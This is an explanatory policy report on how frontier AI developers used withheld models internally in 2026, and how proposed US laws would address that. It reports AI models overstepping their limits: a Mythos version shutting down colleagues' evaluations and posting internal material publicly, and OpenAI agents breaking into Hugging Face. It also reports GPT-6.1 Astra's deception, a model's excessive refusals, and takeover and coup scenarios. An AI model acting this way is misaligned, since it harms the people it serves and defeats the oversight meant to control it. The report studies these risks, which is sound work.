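Regulators can easily find OpenAI or Google, but it is much harder for them to know what those companies are running. New York's register will list developers but not their internal models, and both states accept the companies' summaries without checking them. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?*, a conference paper, proposes that developers report on capabilities, usage, safety mitigations and governance. Usage would be the most valuable addition, since a summary of catastrophic risk can leave out most of what staff do with a model.

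### Could Washington stop internal use?

In September 2026 a coalition including the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI, 2026) asked Senate leaders for more examination of models before companies deploy them, "both internally and externally". Existing federal policy was much weaker. An executive order President Trump signed on 2 June had set up a voluntary review before release, according to PPC Land's *Trump signs AI order reviving the safety review he abolished* (2026).

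Three bills would go further. *The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that all three would create a regulator in the Commerce Department and let the government block dangerous models. They differ more on whether the government could also stop a developer from using its own model.

| Bill | Status on 4 December 2026 | Could the government stop a release? | Could it stop internal use? |
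|---|---|---|---|
| FRONTIER Act | In the House since July; one sponsor has since revised it | Yes | Yes in the July version, if the model poses an imminent catastrophic risk |
| MONITOR Act | New in the Senate on 3 December | Yes, by refusing approval | Not by refusing approval for release alone |
| SAFE AI Act | Discussion draft | Yes | Probably, through tests before internal use and emergency orders |

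None of these bills is law. Bills that have not passed when the current Congress ends on 3 January 2027 will lapse, so the sponsors will almost certainly have to reintroduce theirs in the next Congress. The same deadline applies to the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act.

The FRONTIER Act would create the clearest power over internal use. Ripon Advance's *Obernolte, Franklin offer bipartisan bill to set national rules for advanced AI* (2026) reports that Representative Jay Obernolte, a Republican, proposed the bill on 23 July and that its cosponsors include Lori Trahan, a Democrat. The U.S. House of Representatives' *FRONTIER Act* (2026) defines deployment by third-party access, much as California does. But it would require large developers to explain how they decide whether to use a model internally, and its emergency powers explicitly cover internal use.

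The Office of Rep. Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes how those powers would work. The largest developers would have to hire a licensed outside verifier with access to unredacted records at any time. If the verifier concluded in June that Heron posed an imminent catastrophic risk, it would have 72 hours to refer the case to the Secretary of Commerce. The Secretary could then suspend or restrict Heron's development, deployment or internal use. A provisional order would last 45 days and a final one 90, so together they could stop Heron for about four and a half months before the Secretary had to make a new finding. The developer could demand a quick hearing, at which the Secretary would have to justify the order. The developer could also face fines of up to $10 million a day for each violation.

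This power would let the Secretary stop private use, but only on narrow grounds. The bill's definition of catastrophic risk closely follows California's, so Heron giving its owner an unfair lead would not be grounds to act. The July version would also have stopped states from imposing new duties like those in SB 53. According to Hashim and colleagues, Trahan's revised version does not override stronger state laws, and Obernolte has not formally joined it.

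Senator Adam Schiff announced the MONITOR Act on 3 December in a press release carried by the Targeted News Service. Hashim and colleagues describe it as a full licensing regime that requires a company to get approval before releasing an advanced model. This is stricter than FRONTIER on public release, because models are barred from release by default. It would do less about Heron, because a developer with no plans to release a model has no reason to seek approval. Unless another part of the bill covers internal use, the developer could go on using Heron indefinitely.

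The SAFE AI Act comes closest to what the coalition asked for. It would place government evaluators inside AI companies to test models before both internal and external deployment. Representatives Sara Jacobs, Celeste Maloy and Don Beyer sponsor it, and Maloy is the only Republican formally backing any of the three current versions. In her office's *Jacobs, Maloy, Beyer Release Outline For Sweeping, Bipartisan AI Safety Legislation* (2026), Jacobs describes a "targeted emergency authority to stop dangerous models" that pose a serious and immediate danger. On a natural reading, this includes stopping a developer from running its own model.

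SAFE would also regulate particular uses. The Center for AI Standards and Innovation, the Commerce Department's AI testing office, could require companies to limit how fast capabilities grow and to keep "specified levels of meaningful human oversight". Hashim and colleagues think this would in effect let the Center ban fully automated AI research. Under such a ban, a developer could keep using Heron for its accounts and customer service while people stayed in charge of the research.

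The bill's drawback is that most of it would not take effect for 18 months, although the emergency orders would be available almost at once. If Congress passed it on 1 February 2027, the day Heron's training begins, the delayed measures would start in August 2028. By then the developer's staff would have used Heron for 14 months, and it would probably no longer be their best model.

### What the White House Accord asks

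The companies have made a voluntary promise that covers development. On 29 September 2026, President Trump and leaders of Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chipmaker Nvidia signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. "Super Intelligence" is the administration's new term for AI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, lists the accord's four layers of control.

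Companies should monitor a model's capabilities and alignment (whether it behaves as its developers intend) during both training and deployment. They should watch especially for cyber, biological and chemical risks, and make sure models do not break into outside systems. An internal team and then an independent outside auditor should check that these controls work, and a committee of independent board members should receive the reports and see that the company fixes any problems.

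On paper, the Accord reaches Heron earlier than the European market trigger does, because monitoring starts during training. But it does not limit use, so Heron's developer could comply and still have the model work on its successor. The board would know about this work, but no one would have to tell the public.

The Accord creates no legal duties. Trump called it morally binding, but *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition* (Basu, 2026) describes it as formalising self-regulation, with a vague reference to future laws. Amodei signed it but told reporters it was only "a start". The administration has since put some pressure on developers to carry out the Accord's audits. Hashim and colleagues report that a White House task force gave frontier developers until 31 December to hire outside safety auditors.

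### When the user is a government

European governments kept their armed forces and security services out of the AI Act. Article 2(3) excludes AI systems supplied or used exclusively for military, defence or national security purposes, whatever kind of organisation supplies or uses them. A private contractor running Heron for a defence ministry is therefore exempt, as is the ministry. But because the exclusion covers only exclusive use, the Act would apply if the ministry lent the same system to the police for ordinary investigations. The preamble justifies the exclusion on the grounds that the EU treaties leave national security to the member states. This explains why the EU did not regulate military and security use, but leaves open whether somebody else should.

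The Council of Europe, a separate human rights organisation with 46 member states, made a similar choice in its Framework Convention on Artificial Intelligence, opened for signature in September 2024. The convention does not cover national defence. A state need not apply it to activities that protect its national security, but those activities must still respect international law, including human rights law, and the state's own democratic institutions. The convention also excludes research on systems not yet available for use, unless testing could interfere with human rights, democracy or the rule of law. An intelligence service building its own model could therefore rely on both the research and security exclusions.

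American rules treat government use more indirectly. SB 53 and the July version of the FRONTIER Act both exclude "lawful activity of the Federal Government" from their definitions of catastrophic risk, so a developer need not count any danger from an agency's lawful use of Heron. Memorandum M-25-21, the White House budget office's April 2025 rules for federal agencies' own use of AI, also excludes national security systems.

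The exclusion in the FRONTIER Act would also limit its emergency orders. The Secretary of Commerce could act only on a catastrophic risk as the bill defines it, so an agency's lawful use of Heron could not be the reason for an order. If Heron were dangerous for some other reason, the Secretary could order the developer to stop using it and to cut off everyone who reached it through the developer's servers, including agencies. But the orders apply to frontier developers, which the bill defines as entities that have trained a frontier model or begun to. An agency that held its own copy of the weights and had trained nothing could probably keep running Heron after the developer switched it off.

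## Who kept using the models withheld in 2026?

Heron and its military users are imaginary, but companies and the US government withheld several real frontier models in 2026. Developers' staff could keep using most of these models, and the US National Security Agency (NSA) reportedly used one of them too. Only one model, a research prototype at OpenAI, appears to have lost all its users, according to OpenAI itself.

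### Claude Mythos Preview

When Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview on 7 April, it declined to sell the model to the public because attackers could use its ability to find software flaws as readily as defenders could. *System Card: Claude Mythos Preview* (2026), Anthropic's safety document for the model, gives this reason and adds that the company's safety policy did not require the decision.

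By then Anthropic's staff had been using the model for six weeks. Early signs in training had worried the company enough that, for the first time, it held a new model back from its internal coding tools for a 24-hour review. A small group ran about a dozen quick checks, such as replaying a week of real staff requests and trying to get the model to steal its own weights. The group found no sign of coherent hidden goals, and Anthropic gave staff an early version on 24 February.

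Anthropic says its staff used Mythos heavily in everyday work, beyond testing it. Its examples include tuning code, writing technical tutorials and managing experiments. The company also explored how much of its researchers' work the model could automate. In its survey of 18 people, one thought Mythos could already replace an entry-level researcher, and four gave it an even chance of doing so after three months of work on the software around it.

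Anthropic concluded that Mythos was not speeding up AI research enough to fit two years of progress into one. It was less confident of this than it had been for any earlier model, partly because most of the tests that could have measured the effect had become too easy for Mythos. The company was using a withheld model in the research that leads to the next one, and could only roughly judge how much the model was helping.

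Outside partners had much narrower permission. Through Project Glasswing, Anthropic gave access to organisations that maintain important software. It restricts their use to cybersecurity in one passage of the system card and to "defensive cybersecurity purposes only" in another.

Using the model internally was still risky while it was withheld from the public. Anthropic counted a few dozen significant incidents during internal use, nearly all with earlier versions. When a researcher asked one version to stop a single evaluation, it shut down every similar evaluation that colleagues were running. Another version posted internal technical material on a public web page. The 24-hour review missed the most worrying behaviour, which Anthropic found only by monitoring staff use afterwards. This is a reason for a longer review, although Anthropic found it hard to reproduce long working sessions in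 a test.

The evidence that a spy agency used Mythos is decent but comes from anonymous sources. Axios' *Scoop: NSA using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist* (2026), published on 19 April, cites two sources who said the NSA was using the model. The reported use was awkward because the NSA belongs to the Defense Department, whose leaders had labelled Anthropic a "supply chain risk" and had moved in February to cut it off. Reuters reported in *National Security Agency is using Anthropic's Mythos despite blacklist, Axios reports* (2026) that it could not immediately verify the story, and that Anthropic, the NSA and the department did not immediately respond.

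Two days later, Axios' *Scoop: CISA lacks access to Anthropic's Mythos* (2026) repeated the claim about the NSA and reported that more than 40 companies and organisations had access to the model. The Commerce Department's AI testing office had reportedly also been testing it. The Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), which helps protect civilian government networks, had received a briefing but had no access.

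The difference between "cybersecurity" and "defensive cybersecurity" matters a great deal for the NSA, which both protects American networks and breaks into foreign ones, but hardly at all for an ordinary software company. If the agency accepted the defensive terms, it could use Mythos to find flaws and get them patched, but not to exploit them. If it accepted only the looser terms, or negotiated its own, it might have been free to exploit them too.

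The government may also have wanted to protect its own supply. Claw Times, a minor news site, cites The Verge's account of a Wall Street Journal report that the White House opposed wider access to Mythos. The reported reasons included the risk of cyberattacks and the strain that extra demand would put on the government's own use. This evidence is weak because the claim has passed through three outlets. If it is true, the government helped keep others from getting a withheld model that it was using itself.

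Unauthorised users reached Mythos through an outside contractor, according to the OECD's *Unauthorized Access and Security Concerns Over Anthropic's Mythos AI Model* (2026), an AI-written summary in the organisation's incident monitor.

Once Anthropic announced the model, it disclosed a lot, including the date internal use began and what had gone wrong. This was the first time it had published a system card for a model it was not putting on general sale. By 12 June it had released a newer model, so its staff probably had Mythos-level abilities for at most three and a half months before the public did.

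### The order on foreign nationals

The newer model came in two configurations, Claude Fable 5 and Claude Mythos 5 (Anthropic, 2026). Reuters' *US order cutting access to Anthropic's AI models sparks criticism* (2026) describes Mythos 5 as unrestricted and open to only a small number of users. Fable 5 was the version for everyone else.

On Friday 12 June, the Commerce Department told Anthropic to get a licence before letting any foreign person use either model. The rule applied worldwide and to Anthropic's own foreign employees, according to the law firm Mayer Brown's briefing *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026). American export law has long treated showing controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export to that person's country. Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick's letter went further, stretching laws about transferring sensitive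 technology to cover the "mere usage" of a model, according to Bloomberg's *Lutnick's Anthropic Crackdown Claims New Power Over AI Models* (2026).

Although the order concerned only foreigners, Anthropic cut off every customer. Bloomberg's *Anthropic Shuts Down Mythos Access After Sweeping US Order* (2026) reports that it did this to ensure compliance, presumably because it could not quickly check every user's nationality. The Express Tribune's *Anthropic disables top-tier AI models after US order limiting foreign access* reports that Amazon's cloud business, which also sold the models, said Anthropic had asked it to revoke access for "all users in all regions". Anthropic's other models stayed on sale.

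The order left Americans free to use the models. A Canadian safety researcher at Anthropic would have needed a licence, but an American accountant there would not. American government agencies would not have needed one either. Anthropic's shutdown covered customers. It is unclear whether its American staff kept using the models, but the order did not require them to stop.

Some partners may also have kept an older withheld model. WireByte's *US Order Halts Global Access to Anthropic's AI Model* (2026) reported a week later that early testers, including the security firms Dragos and Cisco, still had preview access. WireByte is a small site, so this needs better confirmation. The report would fit Anthropic's statement that its other models were unaffected, if Mythos Preview was one of them. In that case, selected companies kept a model Anthropic had thought too dangerous to sell, while the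 public lost the version it had judged fit for release.

The public learned about the order from Anthropic, which announced it the same day. The company called it a "misunderstanding" and warned that applying the same standard to every company would stop nearly all new frontier releases. An American official confirmed that the letter existed, but the government did not publish it, as Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* points out. Anthropic could give no reason for the order beyond "national security". By 30 June, according to Mayer Brown, the department had authorised release to specific trusted partners. Selected organisations were again getting access before the public, but this time the government had a say in choosing them.

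### Thirteen days with GPT-5.6

Later that month, two White House offices, the Office of the National Cyber Director and the Office of Science and Technology Policy, asked OpenAI to offer GPT-5.6 only to a small set of partners at first, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026). They cited security concerns and were still building a system for testing new models. Axios called this the first time the US government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before its release.

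On 26 June OpenAI opened a preview to about 20 companies. It is not entirely clear how much control the government had over the list. Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026) says that the government approved the companies' participation, which would mean it could have struck names off. OpenAI's blog post, which Fortune (2026) quotes, says only that their participation "has been shared with the government". According to The Decoder, Altman told his staff that the government would approve access "on a customer by customer basis", which supports Axios' account.

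OpenAI described the arrangement as voluntary, unlike the order against Anthropic. It resembled the voluntary review in President Trump's June order, which lets companies show the government a powerful model up to 30 days before a broader release. Such an arrangement can give a government access to the model while it decides which customers must wait.

Axios' *Scoop: Trump administration lifts restrictions on OpenAI's GPT 5.6* (2026) reported the government's approval on 7 July, and OpenAI set the public launch for 9 July, 13 days after the preview began. The restriction applied to customers, so OpenAI's staff could use GPT-5.6 throughout. They could also use it without some of the safeguards in customers' versions. OpenAI switched these off when it tested the model's hacking skills in July, so that the results would show its full ability.

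### The prototype that OpenAI locked away

During those July tests, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. GPT-5.6 took part, but a model that OpenAI had never announced caused most of the damage. *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (OpenAI, 2026) calls it Internal Model 1. It was about the same size as the strongest version of GPT-5.6, and OpenAI had trained it to be persistent and to work with other agents. Its reinforcement learning had begun in May or June, alongside that of several other research models that OpenAI did not plan to release.

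According to OpenAI's technical report, only a small number of staff used the prototype, and only for internal research. Its private use was therefore narrower than that of Mythos, which Anthropic gave to its staff generally. The prototype was also better hidden, since the public learned about it only because it attacked another company.

OpenAI (2026) said on 21 July that the incident involved "an even more capable pre-release model", which misleadingly suggested a coming product. A week later the company clarified that the model was an internal prototype and "was never intended for public release". The correction mattered for estimating the gap between internal and public models, because a pre-release model closes the gap when it goes on sale, while a prototype like this one could have stayed ahead of public models indefinitely.

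OpenAI then withdrew the prototype from its own researchers in stages. By 23 July it had shut down the work that used this family of models and locked down the weights. On 25 July it stopped all training and use of the prototype and of models derived from it. On 28 July it told the public that it had "deactivated, encrypted, and restricted it from research access". The next day it shut down one more checkpoint, or saved version, from the same family, which had been in light use. The public statement may have been accurate about the prototype. But OpenAI took more than a week after tracing the break-in to find and stop every related copy on its own computers, which suggests that outsiders would struggle to do the same.

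OpenAI moved the prototype's weights into restricted storage, removed the copies from their old research locations and began replacing the encryption keys. It did not say that it had destroyed the weights. Its report also sets conditions for switching models back on for particular jobs, including a restricted environment and monitoring. The prototype is therefore best described as out of use for now.

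Outside experts have checked parts of this story. OpenAI hired the security firm CrowdStrike to validate its key findings, and METR investigated the models' behaviour with Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI. Their work is good evidence about the break-in but much weaker evidence about who can open the encrypted files today.

After the incident, OpenAI paused reinforcement learning on the latest models it meant to release, and its largest planned run was still on hold on 26 August. OpenAI continued to use its finished models during the pause, including to search its critical infrastructure for weaknesses, a use few people would object to.

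### GPT-6.1 Astra

In August OpenAI briefly restricted its own use of a model that it still intended to sell. Axios' *OpenAI slows release of Astra model citing cyber capabilities* (2026) reports that the company could not rule out "critical" hacking abilities in its next model, GPT-6 Astra. OpenAI expanded its safety tests and paused internal activities that did not meet stricter security requirements. These measures went further than Anthropic's 24-hour review, although activities that met the requirements could continue.

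Despite the restriction, OpenAI gave its staff access to Astra weeks before the public release in September. Its developer and marketing teams used the model to edit three hours of camera footage into a promotional video, according to the launch announcement. By then, OpenAI had a new requirement that a model pass tests of its behaviour before staff could work with it. Its safety overview for Astra describes this as a "blocking alignment evaluation process before internal use".

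On 28 September, the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI had scrapped the release of GPT-6.1 Astra, which was due in October. Saachi Jain, OpenAI's head of safety systems, said the model had done poorly on alignment tests, was more prone to deception than earlier models and was more likely to exceed its instructions in pursuit of a task (Jackson, 2026, *Scrapping Astra 6.1 looks like a good call*). People had expected it to be a major improvement on GPT-6 Astra, especially at working without human help (Gangwar, 2026, *OpenAI cancels GPT-6.1 Astra because it lied, cheated, and accessed apps*).

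It is unclear from news of GPT-6.1's cancelled release whether OpenAI's staff kept using the model. They certainly ran it during testing. They may also have had it for everyday work, since OpenAI gave them GPT-6 Astra weeks before its launch and the cancellation came only weeks before GPT-6.1's planned launch. But if GPT-6.1 failed the new evaluation that blocks internal use, most of them should never have had it. If it passed that evaluation and failed a stricter one before release, staff might still be using it now.

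Who kept using GPT-6.1 matters more than who kept using the other withheld models, because OpenAI withheld it for the way it behaved. Withholding a model that is good at hacking keeps it away from most criminals, but keeping a deceptive model inside the company puts it close to the code and training systems where deception could do the most harm. Jackson gives OpenAI credit for cancelling the release but objects that a private company should not make that decision. The same objection probably applies to the decision about internal use, which gets much less attention.

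### Withheld from whom?

The table sorts the five main episodes by who lost access.

| Model | Who withheld it | Who could still use it | For how long | Withheld from |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Mythos Preview | Anthropic | Staff, more than 40 organisations and reportedly the NSA | From 24 February; a newer model was out by 12 June | The public only |
| Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5 | Commerce Department; Anthropic extended the cut-off to all customers | Americans, under the order's terms; trusted partners by 30 June | From 12 June | Some nationalities on paper, all customers in practice |
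| GPT-5.6 | OpenAI, at the White House's request | Staff and about 20 companies | 26 June to 9 July | The public only |
| OpenAI's prototype | OpenAI | A few researchers until late July; then nobody, by OpenAI's account | Since late July | Everyone |
| GPT-6.1 Astra | OpenAI | Unclear | Since late September | The public, and perhaps everyone |

OpenAI withheld the prototype from the public but kept using it until a break-in at another company led OpenAI to shut it down. No law or earlier promise had required it to do so. Mythos also misbehaved inside Anthropic, on a much smaller scale, and Anthropic responded by retraining it while staff kept working with it.

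Only the Commerce order restricted part of a developer's workforce by law. It did so by nationality, which is a poor guide to what someone will do with a model, but the order shows that a government can impose restrictions inside a company. The order applied only to foreign persons, so it needed no exemption for the American government's own agencies.

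## Who benefits when a model is used privately but not released?

Most of the benefit goes to the developer, whose staff can work with the withheld model while rivals and customers use weaker ones. Thibault Sottiaux, who leads OpenAI's coding tool Codex, was unusually open about this when GPT-6 Astra went on sale in September. *Living One Model Ahead* (Liberty, 2026) quotes him calling Astra "probably our biggest competitive advantage while it wasn't generally available". He added that the model had made his colleagues so productive that OpenAI moved some of its plans forward by six months. He was promoting the model that week, so the six-month figure is more a sales claim than a measurement.

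### Faster AI research

OpenAI and Anthropic both published figures in 2026 on how much of their research their own models do. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) counts the hours worked by its agents, models that carry out tasks with little supervision. By mid-August, agents ran for 3.1 eight-hour days for every day that a person in the research organisation worked. Before June, agents worked fewer hours in total than people did. Hours measure effort rather than results, and people still had to step in at least once in more than half of the successful tasks that would take a person four to eight hours.

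By November, agents were completing 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks on their own, according to *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026). They were best at monitoring training runs, but failed three quarters of the complex coding tasks for inference (running a finished model).

Anthropic said in September that Claude "leads" 26% of its AI research and development (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). The company also tests every new model on the same task, speeding up code that trains a small AI model. A skilled researcher needs four to eight hours to make the code run four times faster. Anthropic reports that Claude Opus 4 made it run about three times faster on average in May 2025, and that Mythos Preview made it run about 52 times faster in April 2026. Real training runs would not speed up nearly as much, because the result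 depends on how much the starting code can be improved.

Models are worse at choosing what to try next. Anthropic picked 129 moments when a researcher had taken a wrong turn, then asked its models for a better step. A separate model, which could see how each session ended, preferred Mythos Preview's suggestion to the researcher's 64% of the time. But at 127 other moments, when the researcher had chosen well, it preferred the models' suggestions only about 20% of the time.

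After working with Anthropic's internal data for 11 weeks, METR estimated that the company was improving its models about twice as fast as before. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) gives a range of 1.1 to 2.9 times, depending on how one analyses the benchmarks, and 1.4 times if the analysis includes other companies' models. METR was confident that growth in training compute did not explain the acceleration, and tentatively credited AI assistance with about 80% of it.

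Outsiders cannot check much of this. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other developers move faster. Chan and Huamani (2026) report in *Anthropic is rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls* that METR also thought Anthropic's public risk report from August understated the acceleration. In that report, Anthropic said that AI was speeding up research, "but not yet by a factor of 2". According to Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026), the private version put the central estimate just below two, and METR calculated 1.97 from one of its indicators. The public statement was accurate, but most readers would have imagined a smaller number.

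These figures are much lower than the fourfold gain in output that Anthropic's research staff reported in March. *My picture of the present in AI*, an outside estimate from just before the Mythos announcement, put the speed-up in research engineering at about 1.6 times. The numbers measure different things, and part of the difference comes from bottlenecks. If a share *p* of a project goes *s* times faster and the rest stays the same, the whole project goes 1 / ((1 − *p*) + *p*/*s*) times faster. A model that makes half the work ten times faster therefore speeds up the project by only 1.8 times. Code review is already a bottleneck at Anthropic, because people cannot review code as fast as Claude writes it.

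Like the March poll, none of these figures isolates the gain from having a model before rivals do.

### Business, cyber operations and political power

A strong model also improves the rest of its developer's business. In April 2026 Claude made more than 800 fixes that cut one class of errors in Anthropic's service by a factor of a thousand. The engineer in charge thought the work would have taken a person four years. Anthropic expects the skills of a model that can automate AI research to carry over to other sciences, which would give a developer with private access a head start on discoveries in fields where it has never competed. The company's evidence for this forecast so far comes almost entirely from software and AI research.

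The advantage is easier to demonstrate in cyber operations. In the first weeks of Project Glasswing, Mythos Preview found more than ten thousand serious flaws in important software, faster than the project's partners could patch them. That backlog gives an intelligence agency with private access to the model more time to exploit such flaws.

Political power is the most speculative gain and potentially the largest. A coup normally needs the cooperation of many soldiers and officials, any of whom may refuse. In *AI-Enabled Coups* (2025), Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar argue that advanced AI could do much of the work of these people, so a small group might no longer need their consent. They list exclusive access to the strongest systems as one of the main risk factors. A head of state or company leader could use such a system to plan strategy, break into computers or develop weapons, while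 opponents had nothing comparable for defense. Davidson and his coauthors also worry about AI systems that are loyal to one leader, perhaps secretly.

A deployment ban that still allows internal use creates this kind of exclusive access, although the models of 2026 are probably far from able to replace an army's officers.

### How far ahead are insiders?

The gap between a model's private use and its release has varied a lot. Buck, in *How useful is the information you get*, a post on Redwood Research's blog, notes that OpenAI kept o1, an early model trained to reason step by step, secret for ten months. The gap for GPT-4 was seven months. Buck guesses that working inside a frontier company is worth about as much as seeing 2.5 months into the future, but this estimate covers only what employees learn, not their use of the newest models.

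*Model access for third-parties*, an essay from late June 2026, predicts that public models will trail the best internal ones by three to six months. Staff had Mythos Preview for at most three and a half months before the public got a comparable model, which is at the low end of that range.

Brinton's *If it's not safe for the public, it's not safe* uses METR's chart of Anthropic's models instead of release dates. The chart places each internal model at the date when most employees could use it. From late February to late September 2026, the best internal model was on average about 5 points ahead of the best public one on the chart's capability index, or 5.4 points allowing for the time when Fable 5 was off the market. This is better evidence than a guess about months because it compares capability directly. However, it covers only one company, and converting the gap into months requires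 knowing how fast the index was rising.

Insiders can also have an advantage when everyone nominally has the same model. *Model access for third-parties* lists safeguards, prices, usage limits and the ability to fine-tune as further sources of this advantage. Its author expected safeguards to matter little, but several researchers disagreed in the comments. One, who works on strategy at the research group Forethought, said Fable 5 often refused to help, even with reviewing documents.

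A laboratory can also use a model more heavily than a subscriber can, and releasing the model would not close that gap. *The Labs ‘Live in the Future’, and Fear It* (Parekh, 2026) compares a 36-hour research run inside a laboratory, which used 31 million tokens, with a customer who used a $200 monthly plan to its limit for the same 36 hours and got about 3 million.

### Why the same lag can matter more later

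Let Uplift(T) be the number of times faster AI software research goes with the best internal model at time T than with no AI. If everyone else's model is a fixed lag behind, the holder's advantage is:

Uplift(T) / Uplift(T − lag)

The advantage grows only if progress speeds up, so that each three-month period multiplies uplift by more than the one before. If uplift always doubled every three months, a three-month lead would always give a twofold advantage. *Model access for third-parties* takes figures from an AI Futures Project forecast in which progress speeds up.

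| Forecast date | Best internal model | Its uplift | Uplift three months earlier | Advantage from a three-month lag | Advantage from a six-month lag |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| June 2028 | Can automate coding | 2.8 | 2 | 2.8/2 = 1.4 | 1.9 |
| February 2029 | Outperforms top human experts | 84 | 9 | 84/9 = about 9 | about 25 |
| May 2029 | Superintelligence | 1,700 | 84 | 1,700/84 = about 20 | about 190 |

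In June 2028, a developer with a three-month lead would do research 1.4 times as fast as an outsider using the older model. In May 2029, the same lead would make it 20 times as fast. At that rate, the developer could do in a three-month pause on releases what would take the outsider about five years.

These figures are forecasts from a model, not measurements. The essay's author marks the earlier uplift of 2 in the top row with a question mark, and expects the table to overstate the gap for outside safety researchers because much of their work benefits less from AI than software development does.

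Current estimates give a much smaller advantage. According to *My picture of the present in AI*, the engineering speed-up at OpenAI and Anthropic rose from 1.4 to 1.6 times in roughly the first three months of 2026, a ratio of about 1.14. This probably overstates the contribution of the models alone, since part of the rise came from better tools and from staff learning to use them.

The large numbers depend on whether progress keeps accelerating. METR found no obvious bottleneck that would stop the acceleration over the next year, but the mathematician Noah Giansiracusa was less convinced, telling Scientific American, "Maybe things will speed up; maybe it won't." If progress does keep accelerating, a pause on release becomes steadily more valuable to the companies it is supposed to restrain, unless it also limits their use of the models. Otherwise, a three-month lag is only a useful commercial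 lead.

### The case for private use

Private use can benefit people who never use the model themselves. Safety researchers argue that they need strong models, both to study and to help with their work. OpenAI reasons that an automated AI researcher could also be an automated alignment researcher, and Anthropic has tried something close to this. It gave a group of Claude agents the open safety question of whether a weak model can reliably supervise a stronger one. Two human researchers recovered 23% of the performance lost to weak supervision in about a week. The agents recovered 97%, using about $18,000 of computation and 800 hours of combined work.

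The result did not transfer cleanly to full-sized models, and people had chosen the question and the scoring. It is still a good reason not to lock every strong model away, but it does not show that only the developer's staff should have access. One commenter on *Model access for third-parties* expects most good safety work to take place outside the leading company by the time it matters most. If so, keeping the best model inside that company would slow most of the people working on safety.

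The most convincing argument for private use is that it gives defenders a head start, at least for models that are good at hacking. Criminals could not use the flaws that Glasswing's partners patched before those criminals had a similar model. The benefit depends on the partners using their time well, and it shrinks once another developer sells an equally capable model.

Withholding a model also prevents some misuse altogether. Besides cyberattacks, the main fear is that a model could help someone make a biological weapon. Opinion inside Anthropic and OpenAI has moved toward withholding models. *Anthropic and OpenAI employees fear unreleased AI models are too unsafe* (Mills, 2026) draws on more than two dozen sources who described the internal debates to Axios. According to Parekh's summary, many employees of both companies no longer believe they can safely release their most capable models.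 Some want to keep future models for internal use only, while others question whether to train them at all. If the danger is that people lose control of the model, the second group's position is more consistent, because restricting a model to internal use does not prevent that.

Finally, secrecy may preserve a lead over rival states. Competitors can use a public model in their own AI research, or train their models on its output, a technique called distillation. Anthropic warns that a slowdown that lets the least cautious developers catch up could leave everyone less safe. A government that trusts its own country's laboratories more than foreign ones has some reason to let the domestic laboratories keep using the models they withhold. Foreign governments will find this less reassuring and may speed up their own projects in response.

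### The case against delaying release alone

*Beware delaying public deployment*, an essay on an AI Futures Project blog, recommends against delaying a release unless the developer also slows down development and internal use. It starts from a takeover scenario in which release looks like the moment to intervene. A company uses one model internally to build a stronger one, then releases it. If the new model has the goal and the ability to take over, it does so after release, when it can reach far more of the world.

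By then it is probably too late, because the model that did the research has shaped its successor's goals. The essay cites AI 2027, a fictional scenario in which a model called Agent-4 automates AI research in late 2027 and builds Agent-5, a superintelligence with goals its makers did not intend. By December, company and government leaders are deferring to Agent-5. Its descendant first kills people in 2030, years after humans lost their chance to stop it. The same reasoning applies if the model doing the research secretly serves a small group of people.

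When release is delayed, fewer people understand what the newest models can do, so governments and the public react late. Power concentrates in the organisations that have access. The public also loses useful applications, including tools that might help people work out what is true or reach agreements. A limited release only partly solves these problems, since a few chosen partners will not reveal a model's abilities as thoroughly as millions of users would. Patel (2026) also argues in *Anthropic & OpenAI should release their secret internal models* that wide use helps developers find and correct alignment problems.

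The essay concedes that delaying the first models that could cause a catastrophe probably reduces the risk from misuse in the short term. Over one to five years the effect is less clear, because defenders also learn from a release what to prepare for. A country could keep a wide gap between private and public models so that defenders always had better models than attackers. But that would take a lot of discipline, and if a much stronger model suddenly became public, society would face the whole jump in capability at once.

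A company could also promise not to release a model until it is safe. The author doubts that this promise would hold for a superhuman model, which might behave well during tests to hide its goals, or outmanoeuvre the people deciding on its release. Competition would also push the company to release the model, and spies might steal the weights.

The author thinks the biggest downside of releasing a model may be that it speeds up everyone's AI research. Anthropic has begun to block some research uses of its public models, which could reduce this effect. But the company's staff can still use a model for work its customers can't, so the block preserves the part of the gap between internal and public use that matters most for building a successor.

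There is also the political objection that delaying releases might be a first step towards limits on internal use, because it gets companies and legislators used to the idea that a finished model may have to be held back. The author accepts that this is quite possible but wants people who support delays for that reason to admit it, at least to themselves.

The argument is strongest for models that can do most AI research by themselves. A rule that stops customers from using such a model but lets it build its successor seems to restrict the wrong use. The argument is weaker for models like Mythos Preview, which the author would have released soon after training. An immediate release would have given attackers the same ability to find flaws before defenders had patched any of the ten thousand that Glasswing found. A short delay for patching was probably worth it, and Anthropic could have kept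 the model out of its own AI research during that time.

### How long can a company afford not to sell?

Competition limits how long a developer can keep a good model to itself. Buck thinks that if OpenAI held back a leading model for seven months now, as it did with GPT-4, rivals would sell something similar first.

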